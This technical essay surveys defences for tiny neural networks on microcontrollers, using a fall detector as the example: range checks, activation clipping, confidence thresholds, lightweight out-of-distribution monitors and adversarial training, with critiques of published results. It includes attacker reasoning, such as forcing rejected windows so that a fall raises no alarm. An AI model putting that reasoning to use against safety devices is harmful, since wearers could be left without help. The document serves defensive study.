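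Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* that simple detectors could match complex ones on four industrial datasets, which suggests that the checks don't have to be complicated. But attacks in a fixed dataset can't adapt to the detector being tested, so this comparison is closer to Urbina and colleagues' first experiments than to their work on a stealthy attacker.

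A detector can catch attacks that stay below the threshold by examining the noise in the errors instead of their size. An abstract on CPS-VO, an online archive of research on systems that combine computers with physical equipment, describes a scheme that trains a classifier to recognise each sensor by its noise, with more than 90% accuracy. On a water treatment testbed, the scheme detected attacks designed not to trigger statistical detectors. It should work best against someone who replaces the readings with invented ones. Sound only adds to the real sensor's output, so much of the sensor's own noise may remain.

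Urbina and colleagues measured pH, water levels and the frequency of a power grid, where a small error does little damage. None of these experiments measured the labels of a neural network, where an error too small to matter for a pump can change the class assigned to a window.

Software for microcontrollers can also learn to recognise abnormal readings. Antmicro's *Zephyr Sensor Anomalies* (2026), a guide to one such library, trains a small network on sensor data labelled normal or anomalous and runs it on a simulated board with two accelerometers. This replaces fixed limits with a second network, which may have its own weaknesses.

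### Clip the reading or reject the window?

When a reading fails a check, the program can replace the reading or discard the whole window. In the linear detector, a spike from 1 g to 9 g shifts the score by up to 0.08, and clipping the spike to 4 g reduces this to 0.03. The network still produces a label, but the label doesn't show that a reading failed the check. If the sensor was faulty and the true value was 1 g, the clipped reading of 4 g is still wrong.

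If the program rejects the window instead, it has no label for those two seconds. This is safer when a wrong label would trigger something dangerous. For a fall detector it could be the worst choice, because the impact of a person hitting the floor may well exceed 4 g, or change the reading by more than 2 g in 0.02 seconds, and the checks would then discard the windows that contain falls.

Rejecting readings also gives an attacker another way to hide a fall. They can make the readings fluctuate enough to fail the rate check, instead of making the model output "walking". The model then outputs no label, and the alarm stays silent. Trippel and colleagues produced fluctuating readings in most of the accelerometers they tested.

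A sensible compromise is to clip an isolated bad reading, record the clipping, and reject the window only if several readings fail. The device could then treat a rejected window as a possible fall and ask the wearer to press a button, or report a fault if the rejections continue.

Urbina and colleagues call the response to alerts one of the biggest challenges for future work. They describe an earlier system that ignored its sensors after an alarm and estimated the state of the plant from its commands alone. Its designers focused on ensuring that a false alarm could never drive the plant into an unsafe state. A fall detector's designer should likewise ask what happens to a wearer who falls during a rejected window.

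### Limits inside the network

A designer can also limit the values passed from one layer to the next. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that does this to protect networks from hardware faults, such as a high-energy particle flipping a single bit during a calculation.

A flipped bit does the most harm when it changes a value by a large amount. In one example, a fault turns 2 into 1,026, and the next layer spreads the error across many units. Ranger runs the network on about 20% of the training data, records the largest value after each activation function (the nonlinear step, such as ReLU), and then clips any larger value to that maximum. It applies the same limit to certain operations that follow, such as picking the largest of several neighbouring values. If the recorded maximum is 10,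 the faulty 1,026 becomes 10, an error that the network can often tolerate.

The researchers injected thousands of single-bit faults into six classifiers. Ranger cut the share of faults that changed the label from 14.92% to 0.44%. It didn't reduce fault-free accuracy on any network, and it added about 0.5% more computation on average. The researchers used only ten inputs for each network and left out faults in the final layer, where limits don't help.

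They compared ways to handle an excessive value, a choice similar to the one between clipping and rejecting. When they set such values to zero in one large image network, it mislabelled three out of five images. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that discarding a large value can do more harm than reducing it. In a network that steers a car, lowering the limit from the highest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile gave more protection from faults, but raised the average steering error from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

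Chen and colleagues tested 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but not 8-bit. An int8 network already clips its values at every layer, so Ranger might add little to it.

Such limits may also help against backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, makes the network output a chosen label. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) reports that triggers cause unusually large values inside the network. Limiting those values made the attack succeed much less often while keeping the network accurate.

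Small calculated perturbations work by adding up many slight shifts, so every value inside the network can stay within its normal range. Chen and colleagues didn't consider adversarial inputs, but other researchers had already proposed a similar limit as a defence against them. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced ReLU with a bounded version:

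f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t)

They argued that capping ReLU's output at t makes the network more stable, because no output can then change by more than t, whatever the weights are. With ordinary ReLU, a change δ in the input can change the output by as much as M × ‖δ‖, where M depends on the weights and may be huge.

That limit holds, but it is too loose to keep the label from changing. If t = 1 and the fall detector's four outputs lie between 0 and 1, the limit still allows "falling" to drop from 1 to 0 and "walking" to rise from 0 to 1. The limit also doesn't get tighter as the perturbation gets smaller.

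Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran their L2 attack on networks with the activation bounded at t = 1. They rebuilt the defence from its description because they couldn't obtain the original code. The attack succeeded every time. The average change it needed rose by about 5% on handwritten digits, from 2.04 to 2.14, and by about 4% on CIFAR-10, from 0.56 to 0.58. The full defence also trained the network on images with random noise. Noise training alone raised the average change to 2.66 on digits and 0.66 on CIFAR-10, and adding the bounded activation left these almost unchanged, at 2.58 and 0.67.

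## Does rejecting low-scoring predictions help?

A program can also refuse to act on a label with a low score. This takes one comparison per window. It catches many ordinary mistakes and some unfamiliar inputs, but does little against an attacker who knows about it, because a network can give a wrong label a very high score.

### Errors avoided and correct labels refused

A score threshold τ accepts a label only if the highest softmax score is at least τ. Suppose the fall detector's last layer produces 4 for "falling", 1 for "walking" and 0 for "still" (we leave out "running" to keep the arithmetic short). The score for "falling" is

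e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94

With τ = 0.9 the program accepts the label and the alarm goes off. With τ = 0.95 it rejects the window.

Raising τ removes more wrong labels, but also more right ones. Suppose the network labels 940 of 1,000 test windows correctly, and τ = 0.9 rejects 40 of the 60 wrong labels and 94 of the 940 right ones. The program then accepts 866 labels, and 97.7% of them are right, compared with 94% before. But 134 windows have no label, and the network had labelled 94 of those correctly. If many of the 94 were falls, the detector has become worse at detecting falls even though its accuracy went up, so a designer should count rejected falls separately.

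### Why scores rise far from the training data

Tripling the three outputs to 12, 3 and 0 raises the score for "falling" from 0.94 to 0.9999. Softmax depends on the differences between the outputs, and those differences have tripled.

If a network uses ReLU and has no bias terms, tripling every input reading triples every output. A window of movement data with every reading tripled may therefore get a higher score than the original, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

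Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in ReLU networks with constant terms. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, and it moves outwards in a straight line. Such a network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each output has the form

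vᵢ = α·cᵢ + aᵢ

where cᵢ and aᵢ no longer change. The class with the largest cᵢ pulls further ahead as α grows, and its score approaches 1. The proof covers almost every starting input and requires only that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

A common way to correct exaggerated scores is to divide all the outputs by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 3 turns 12, 3 and 0 back into 4, 1 and 0. But if the input grows until the outputs are 36, 9 and 0, the top score is 0.9999 again. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, give every class nearly the same score when the input is far from the data.

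### What clipping changes

An int8 network only accepts readings from −128 to 127. Once every non-zero reading in a window has reached one of those limits, multiplying the window by a larger number no longer raises the score, which may already be above the threshold.

Hein and colleagues tested something close to this with four image networks. They multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that raised the top score to 99.9%, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still scored above 95%. These weren't int8 networks, but the limit on the inputs works the same way.

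The int8 network also clips the outputs of its last layer. If one integer step represents 0.1 and the zero-point is 0, the largest possible output is 12.7. Outputs of 15 and 13 both become 12.7, so neither class can score above 0.5 and the program rejects the window. Outputs of 15 and 3 become 12.7 and 3, and the score is still 0.9999 before rounding. Clipping can therefore lower a score by accident, but it doesn't correct the label. A threshold of 0.999 would reject every window, because the highest score Google's format can store is 255/256, or about 0.996.

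### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

In ordinary use, right predictions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. The paper reports 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for a harder set of photographs with 100 classes.

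Wrong labels still had high scores, averaging 86% on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, so a threshold of 0.5 would have caught few of the mistakes. The designer has to set the threshold τ from measured scores, because a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the label has an 80% chance of being right.

For unfamiliar inputs, AUROC measures how well the score separates them from familiar ones. It was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 network when the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes, but only 0.85 for the digit network when they were printed letters, which the network labelled as digits with an average score of 92%. Letters look more like digits than scenes look like cats or lorries. A fall detector may have the same problem when someone drops heavily into a chair, because the movement resembles a fall. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper, so these figures are not evidence about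 attacks.

Later methods tried to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. ODIN uses temperature scaling and nudges each input in the direction that raises its score. Calculating that nudge normally requires a gradient, which is a lot of computation for a small chip.

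### An attacker can ask for a high score

An attacker who knows the rejection threshold τ can aim for a wrong label with a score above it. If τ = 0.9 and all but the top two classes have negligible scores, the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest by about ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker would set κ, the minimum logit margin, to at least 2.2.

The threshold makes this attack harder. In the example with outputs of 4, 1 and 0, "falling" leads "walking" by 3. To change the label, the attacker has to shift this difference by 3 without a threshold and by about 5.2 with τ = 0.9. If the outputs change roughly in proportion to the perturbation, the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.7 times as large.

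But an attacker who wants to hide the fall only needs the program to reject the window, not to label it "walking". Reducing the lead of "falling" from 3 to about 2.4 takes its score below the threshold of 0.9. This shift of 0.6 is a fifth of what the attacker would need without a threshold. Unless the device treats rejected windows as possible falls, the threshold makes this attack much easier.

Hein and colleagues measured scores on attacked images. They also tested ACET, a training method in which half of each batch is noise. ACET searches near each noise image for the version with the highest score and lowers that score. The table gives the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 networks for separating ordinary test images from five other kinds of input.

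| Input | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Photographs of other objects | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise its score | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| Attacked test images | 0.034 | 0.512 |

With ordinary training, an attacked image scored higher than a genuine one about 97% of the time, so a threshold would have kept the attacked images and rejected some of the genuine ones. ACET worked very well on noise and house numbers, but genuine images outscored attacked ones only about half the time. On the other three datasets, they did so between 27% and 78% of the time. These attacks used a large budget (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10), so a smaller budget might produce lower scores.

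### Monitors that fit on a microcontroller

A standard way to get more reliable scores is a deep ensemble, which averages the scores that several separately trained networks give the same input. This multiplies the storage and running time. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) reduces both by attaching several small output layers to the end of a single network. During training, temporary outputs partway through the network help make the small layers differ from one another. The designer then deletes the temporary outputs, and the device averages the predictions of the small layers.

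Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, took a different approach. Their monitor predicts the values in a layer from those in the layer before it, along with how much each value normally varies. It then calculates

e = average of ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the actual value, μᵢ the predicted one and σᵢ its expected spread. If a value normally lies within 0.5 of its prediction and is now 2 away, it contributes 16 to the average instead of about 1. The device does this at two layers and combines the results, so it can notice unusual processing even when the final score is high.

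The next table gives the AUROC for small networks that recognise digits, spoken words and CIFAR-10 photographs. The "wrong labels" columns include mistakes on inputs corrupted by noise, fog and similar effects. The unfamiliar inputs are pictures of clothing, words outside the vocabulary and house numbers.

| Method | Digits: wrong labels | Digits: unfamiliar | Words: wrong labels | Words: unfamiliar | Photos: wrong labels | Photos: unfamiliar |
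|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Generalised ODIN | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

For spoken words, the plain score was almost as good as QUTE. For digits, it failed completely on unfamiliar inputs, because the network nearly always scored clothing higher than digits. Hein and colleagues, however, got 0.972 on the same two datasets with a different network. A designer therefore has to test the threshold on the network that will go into the product, rather than rely on someone else's result.

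SNAP-UQ has the highest figure in every column except the last, but the comparison isn't independent. Lamaakal and colleagues probably copied the other methods' figures from Ghanathe and Wilton instead of running the methods again, since the two sets of figures match to the second decimal place.

Their measurements of memory and speed are harder to accept. For spoken words on the smaller of two boards, they list the following:

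| Version | Storage | Working memory | Time per prediction | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 140 KB | 60 KB | 170 ms | 6.0 mJ |
| With SNAP-UQ | 118 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms | 4.7 mJ |
| Deep ensemble | 210 KB | 86 KB | 200 ms | 7.3 mJ |

Adding a monitor can't by itself make a network smaller and a third faster, and the paper's abstract says the monitor adds a few tens of kilobytes of storage. According to a note in the paper, the plain version carries an additional buffer and the SNAP-UQ version merges some operations, so the two programs seem to differ in more than the monitor. An engineer therefore can't use the table to work out how much storage or running time the monitor adds.

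Ghanathe and Wilton compared QUTE with heavier methods. On a board with 2 MB of storage, QUTE ran 47% faster than a deep ensemble. On one with 256 KB of storage and 64 KB of working memory, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was 1.9 KB too large to fit. Ghanathe and Wilton also argue that smaller networks are less overconfident on corrupted images, which would be an advantage on microcontrollers. In their test of four sizes, however, only the largest network had a much wider average gap between its scores and its accuracy, at 0.43. The other three had gaps between 0.25 and 0.28, and the smallest network didn't have the smallest gap.

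Jia and colleagues replaced softmax in their wearable event detector. For each event, such as chewing, the network outputs two numbers, α for evidence that it happened and β for evidence that it didn't. The uncertainty is

u = 2 / (α + β)

With α = 18 and β = 2, the network predicts the event with an uncertainty of 0.1. With α = β = 1, the uncertainty is 1. This uncertainty measure lets the network stop early, at the first or second of its three exits.

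On a microcontroller with 128 KB of working memory, the detector used 49 KB of it and 142 KB of storage. A five-network ensemble needed 75 KB and 280 KB. The detector took as little as 83 ms per prediction and used 13.9 mJ, compared with 717 ms and 116 mJ for the ensemble. The 83 ms apparently applies to the loosest uncertainty limit, at which windows leave by the first exit. That exit is less accurate than the last, at 83% compared with 91% for sounds recorded inside the ear.

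The researchers illustrated the effect of noise and missing data with eight versions of a chewing signal. The detector labelled seven correctly, with uncertainties from 0.10 to 0.74, and mistook the eighth for walking with an uncertainty of 1.0. A limit of 0.6 would have caught the mistake but also refused two correct labels. The researchers didn't test attacks. The proof by Hein and colleagues also suggests a weakness, since α and β come from a ReLU network. If either grows as the input grows, u shrinks towards zero, even if the input is strange.

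Other monitors save computation by stopping early. *TinyOOD* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023) combines early exits with statistics of the values inside the network and reduces computation by up to 38%. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) puts a separate filter in front of a network that classifies heartbeats, and the network doesn't run if the filter rejects a recording. The filter may have up to 512,000 parameters, or about 512 KB at one byte each, which is twice the storage of the smaller board in the QUTE tests.

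### The normal range of each unit

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues describe a simpler monitor in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. For each class, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every unit's output in a layer over the training data. When the network labels a new input, the monitor counts the units whose output lies between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ for that class, and rejects the input if there are too few.

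For a layer of 16 units in the fall detector, this takes 32 comparisons per window. Storing two one-byte limits per unit for each of the four classes takes 128 bytes.

The vote is necessary because, with many units, at least one will often have an unusual value. If each unit stays within its range 95% of the time and the units are independent, all 16 do so in only 44% of ordinary windows. Allowing up to three units outside their range reduces the share of ordinary windows rejected from 56% to about 0.7%. Real units often respond to the same features, so the actual figure could be quite different.

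When some of the ten handwritten digits were left out of training, monitoring a single layer caught between 44.6% and 73.5% of the unfamiliar digits, and later layers did better. Monitoring four layers together caught 80%. The monitor generally did at least as well as an earlier one that draws boxes around groups of training values, but Hashemi and colleagues still describe both methods' missed inputs and false alarms as a problem for industry. They tested only images and didn't run the monitor on a microcontroller.

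### Thousands of false alarms a day

Suppose the fall detector examines ten overlapping windows a second. That makes 864,000 windows a day. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary windows, it produces

864,000 × 0.01 = 8,640 false alarms a day

ODIN's figure of 4.3% comes from a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs, a common setting in this research. On this device, that threshold would cause 43,200 false alarms a day. To limit false alarms to one a day, the monitor could reject no more than one ordinary window in 864,000.

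Hashemi and colleagues calculate the false alarm rate as a share of the inputs the monitor flagged, so the 9.8% they report for the four-layer monitor can't be used directly in this calculation. If half the test inputs were unfamiliar, with 1,000 of each kind, the monitor would flag 800 unfamiliar inputs and about 87 familiar ones, so it would reject 8.7% of familiar inputs. At that rate, on a device where only one window in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

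### Requiring several windows in a row

The program can wait until several windows in a row fail before it reacts. If each ordinary window has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that three given windows in a row all fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. Waiting for three failures would therefore reduce the false alarms from 8,640 a day to fewer than one.

Real windows aren't independent. At ten windows a second, two successive two-second windows share 95 of their 100 readings on each axis, so whatever made the first one fail is usually still there in the second. Suppose that after one failure the next window has an 80% chance of failing too. The chance of three failures in a row is then

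0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064

That is 6,400 times higher than if the windows were independent. If each unbroken run of failures counts as one event, the device has 1,728 runs a day, and 1,106 of them last at least three windows. The rule therefore removes about a third of the false alarms instead of nearly all.

Non-overlapping windows reduce the correlation, but three of them take six seconds, and a fall may appear in only one. They also don't help if the cause lasts, as with a loose clip or an unusual gait. Waiting is better suited to slow problems. Ghanathe and Wilton average the scores of the last 100 predictions to check whether a network's accuracy has dropped, and *TCUQ* (2025) uses consistency over time to decide when a small device should withhold its label. In tests by Lamaakal and colleagues, their monitor took a median of 41 predictions to detect a drop in accuracy on spoken words,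 compared with 67 for a monitor based on the plain network's output.

The same rule can apply to the label "falling", so that the alarm needs three such labels in a row. An impact stays inside the two-second window for about 20 successive windows, so the extra delay is only 0.2 seconds. An attacker who wants a false alarm now has to fool three successive windows instead of one, although a false signal that lasts can do this easily. But hiding a fall becomes easier, because if the network would have labelled all 20 windows "falling", the attacker can keep the alarm silent by changing every third label, six in all, instead of all 20.

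## How much robustness does training add?

Training can change a network's weights so that a small perturbation no longer changes the label, whereas range checks, score thresholds and most monitors leave the weights as they are. Adversarial training, the best-tested way to do this, gives small networks real protection against small calculated perturbations. But the trained network makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the protection fades once perturbations exceed the size the designer trained for.

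### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every example:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σᵢ max J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where N is the number of training examples and yᵢ is the right label for example xᵢ. The attacker chooses each δᵢ to make the loss as large as possible, and the designer chooses θ to make the result as small as possible.

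Nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly for a large network, so training uses projected gradient descent to get close. For the fall detector, one training step might go like this:

1. Take 64 windows and run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each, using the network's current weights.
2. Keep the original labels, so that an altered recording of a fall still counts as "falling".
3. Calculate how the average loss on the altered windows depends on each weight, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

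The attack has to compute new perturbations at every training step, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer cause errors.

Each step of the attack needs one pass forwards and back through the network. An ordinary training step needs one such pass and an adversarial training step needs eleven, so a one-hour training run takes about eleven hours. The extra computation happens on the engineer's computer. The finished network has the same number of weights and does the same number of multiplications as before, so the device needs no additional memory, time or energy. For this reason, Costa and Pinto consider training defences the easiest kind to move to microcontrollers. They trained float networks and quantised them afterwards, because an int8 network has no exact gradient to train with.

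### Why ordinary accuracy falls

Suppose one of the fall detector's readings averages 1.05 g in falls and 0.95 g in other windows. That is a weak clue, but ordinary training gives it some weight because many weak clues add up. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 g can lower the reading by 0.1 g in falls and raise it by 0.1 g in other windows. The reading then averages 0.95 g in falls and 1.05 g in other windows, so it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

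Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight for this reading towards zero. In the simple linear detector, a reading is worth using only if its averages differ by more than about 2ε, or 0.2 g here. Without the weaker readings, the detector mislabels some unaltered windows it would otherwise have got right, and a larger ε excludes more readings.

### Four training defences on small networks

Costa and Pinto tried four training defences on their three image tasks:

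- Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, as described above.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training, a later version with a loss that also measures how far apart the network's internal representations of the original and altered images are.
- Ensemble adversarial training, which takes its adversarial examples from other networks.
- Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the scores of a first one and uses no adversarial examples.

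The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Accuracies are for the int8 network. The researchers made both attacks on the float version and transferred them to the int8 one. The distance to the border is the average L2 norm of the changes DeepFool needed to change the float network's prediction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Distance to border | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner (L∞) | Average L2 change in that attack |
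|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.08 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 0.26 |
| Projected gradient descent | 81.8% | 0.42 | 73.2% | 18.0% | 0.66 |
| Sinkhorn | 81.3% | 0.45 | 72.3% | 19.0% | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 85.6% | 0.08 | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Distillation | 82.6% | 0.09 | 65.7% | 5.0% | 0.26 |

The border moved furthest in person detection. The average distance to it rose from 0.22 to 2.80 with projected gradient descent and to 2.88 with Sinkhorn training. Spread evenly over the image's 27,648 values, 0.22 is about a third of a brightness level per value, and 2.88 is more than four levels. But the float network's clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 78.7% with projected gradient descent and to 77.9% with Sinkhorn training, so it made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Ensemble training did worst, lowering clean accuracy to 74.9% and moving the border closer, to 0.06.

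The larger distances seem to persist after quantisation. The GeoDA attack uses only predicted labels, so coarse scores don't interfere with it. It reduced the int8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 13% with either ordinary or adversarial training, but adversarial training raised the average change it needed from 2.08 to 5.12.

### Did the defences stop transferred attacks?

Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack is less than 20 points below the undefended network's clean accuracy. The thresholds are therefore 67.5% for CIFAR-10, 71% for person detection and 77% for coffee plants. Any clean accuracy lost to the defence counts towards the 20 points. Adversarial training lowered the person detector's clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

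After adversarial training with projected gradient descent, the int8 networks passed against transferred AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and person detection (81.4%), but fell 0.1 percentage points short of passing on coffee plants (76.9%). All three failed against Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, scoring 18.0%, 42.6% and 29.5% respectively.

A designer wants to know whether an attacker can still fool the int8 network, and adversarial training made this much harder. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 9.8% to 73.2%. Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the four defences reduces the transfer of adversarial examples, by which they mean whether examples that fool the float network also fool its quantised versions. In that sense they are right, since with the two strongest attacks the int8 network was never more than 17.2 points more accurate than the float one.

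Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, and without one an attacker can eventually fool any useful network, so the failures against it don't count heavily against the defence. The defence succeeded in making the CIFAR-10 network harder to fool, since the attack needed changes about 2.5 times as large as on the undefended network.

A better-protected network can even do worse against the pass mark. On DeepFool examples transferred to the int8 CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 78.4% with ordinary training and 43.4% after adversarial training. Adversarial training had forced DeepFool to make changes about five times as large, which no longer disappear in the rounding.

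The person detector's results may also overstate its robustness. After adversarial training, it scored 78.5% on clean images but 88.0% under a direct L∞ Square Attack, and an attack shouldn't raise accuracy. Its scores under direct attacks are all multiples of half a point, as they would be if measured on 200 images, and those images were probably easier than the full test set.

### Defensive distillation hides the border

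In the table, distillation looks almost as robust as adversarial training under AutoAttack, but no more robust than ordinary training under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Gradient masking is the likely reason.

Distillation first trains a teacher network, dividing its outputs by a temperature before the softmax. A high temperature gives less extreme scores, such as 0.80 for "falling" and 0.15 for "running". A student network then learns to reproduce these scores at the same temperature. The student runs on the device with the temperature set to 1.

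Suppose T is 50 and the student learns to give "falling" a lead of 4 over "walking" after the division, which means a lead of 200 before it. When the temperature is set back to 1, the score for "walking" is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The loss and its gradient are then also zero, so an attacker who relies on the scores learns nothing from them, even if the input is close to the border.

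Distillation made the decision boundary of the float CIFAR-10 network harder to find but did not move it. The L∞ Square Attack, which uses the network's scores, left the distilled network with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 6.1% for the ordinary one. The Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels, left the distilled network with 4.5%, and the average size of its changes was 0.19 for both networks.

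One part of AutoAttack uses the values before the softmax, so it should have done better here. Perhaps the test set-up gave it only the softmax outputs. An engineer who tested with AutoAttack alone would have chosen a defence that Carlini and Wagner had already broken in 2016.

### When is the lost accuracy worth it?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on every ordinary input and raises it on attacked ones, so its value depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker, it improves overall accuracy when

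p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (clean accuracy lost)

On CIFAR-10, the int8 network gained 63.4 points of accuracy under transferred AutoAttack and lost 5.7 on clean images. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if more than about 8% of the images come from an attacker. The threshold is about 14% for the person detector and about 1.4% for the coffee network, which lost only one point of clean accuracy.

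Few products face attacks that often, but mistakes under attack may do more harm than ordinary ones. If they are 100 times as harmful, the threshold for CIFAR-10 drops to about 0.09%, or one image in 1,100. But in a fall detector, ordinary mistakes are also serious. If the lost accuracy means more missed falls, the defence could hurt more people than attackers would.

### Penalising steep responses

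Jacobian regularisation tries to make the network less sensitive without running an attack during training. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of all the slopes from inputs to outputs. The fall detector has 300 inputs and 4 outputs, so its Jacobian has 1,200 entries, each of which measures how fast one output changes as one reading increases. Training adds the sum of their squares to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ‖J(x)‖F², where ‖J(x)‖F² = Σₖ Σᵢ (∂vₖ/∂xᵢ)²

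Here vₖ is the network's output for class k before the softmax, and λ sets how much flatness matters compared with getting the labels right. If the outputs change slowly as the input changes, an attacker has to change the input more to reach the decision boundary. This again adds no computation on the device.

The penalty suits L2 budgets better than L∞ ones. The simple linear detector has 300 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, whose squares add up to 0.03. A detector with a single weight of 0.173 and 299 zeros gets the same penalty because its squared weights have the same sum. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1 g, an attacker can shift the first detector's score by 0.3 but the second's by only 0.017. The penalty also measures slopes only at the training examples, and a network can be flat there and steep a short distance away.

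### Weights with three possible values

In *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained with Jacobian regularisation and ternary quantisation, which limits each weight to one of three values (negative, zero or positive). During training, a growing, randomly chosen share of the weights is quantised, so the network can adapt gradually. The final network takes up 410 KB, compared with 4,496 KB for the floating-point version, and fits on a microcontroller with 1 MB of storage.

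The researchers tested the ternary network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and of photographs of house numbers, and on one-second recordings of 12 spoken words. Its accuracy without attacks was 75.6%, 94.3% and 90.6%, respectively. They compared it with two standard small networks under six attacks. On CIFAR-10, the standard network generally did better, both with and without attacks. On house numbers, the ternary network did better against three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Square Attack. On spoken words, it did better against at least five of the six.

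However, the training doesn't appear to include Jacobian regularisation. The paper lists its loss as ordinary cross-entropy, with no added term. It presents a proof that the training software, QKeras, applies the regularisation automatically, because QKeras calculates each layer's Jacobian when it works out how to adjust the weights. But all training by backpropagation does this, including that of the float network, which the paper describes as having no such protection. The calculation alone doesn't penalise large Jacobians, as regularisation would.

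The baselines also raise doubts, because the eight-bit version of the same network was probably badly trained. It scored only 33.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images, less than half the ternary version's accuracy, although eight bits can represent weights much more finely. Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 network lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when they converted it to eight bits.

### Could these attacks get round gradient masking?

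Coarse weights and activations can mask gradients, so the choice of attacks matters. Zakariyya and colleagues included two attacks that don't need gradients, the Square Attack and the Boundary Attack. But in the main comparison, they gave the Square Attack only 10 rounds, compared with 10,000 in its standard schedule. It was allowed to make large changes to the input, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it could hardly search among them in so few rounds. The Boundary Attack, which uses neither gradients nor scores, had up to 5,000 rounds and was a fairer test.

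In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the researchers ran the Square Attack for its full 10,000 rounds with a perturbation budget of 0.05. They attacked the version of their network trained with distillation at a temperature of 50. Such distillation can itself hide the decision boundary from a score-based attack, but the network still did slightly worse than a rival defence that adds random noise.

The gradient attacks also had problems. In a test with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, projected gradient descent took seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 14/255 from where the attack starts. Unless the attack started from a random point, doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 would have made no difference.

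The paper describes no attack tailored to the ternary training and no transfer attack from the float version, even though transfer attacks exposed the masking in Costa and Pinto's undefended int8 networks. The ternary network may be robust, but these tests can't establish that it is.

*Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks* (Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, claimed a larger gain. It reports that, for spoken words, the ternary network was on average 79.5 points more accurate under attack than a standard network.

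| Spoken words | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
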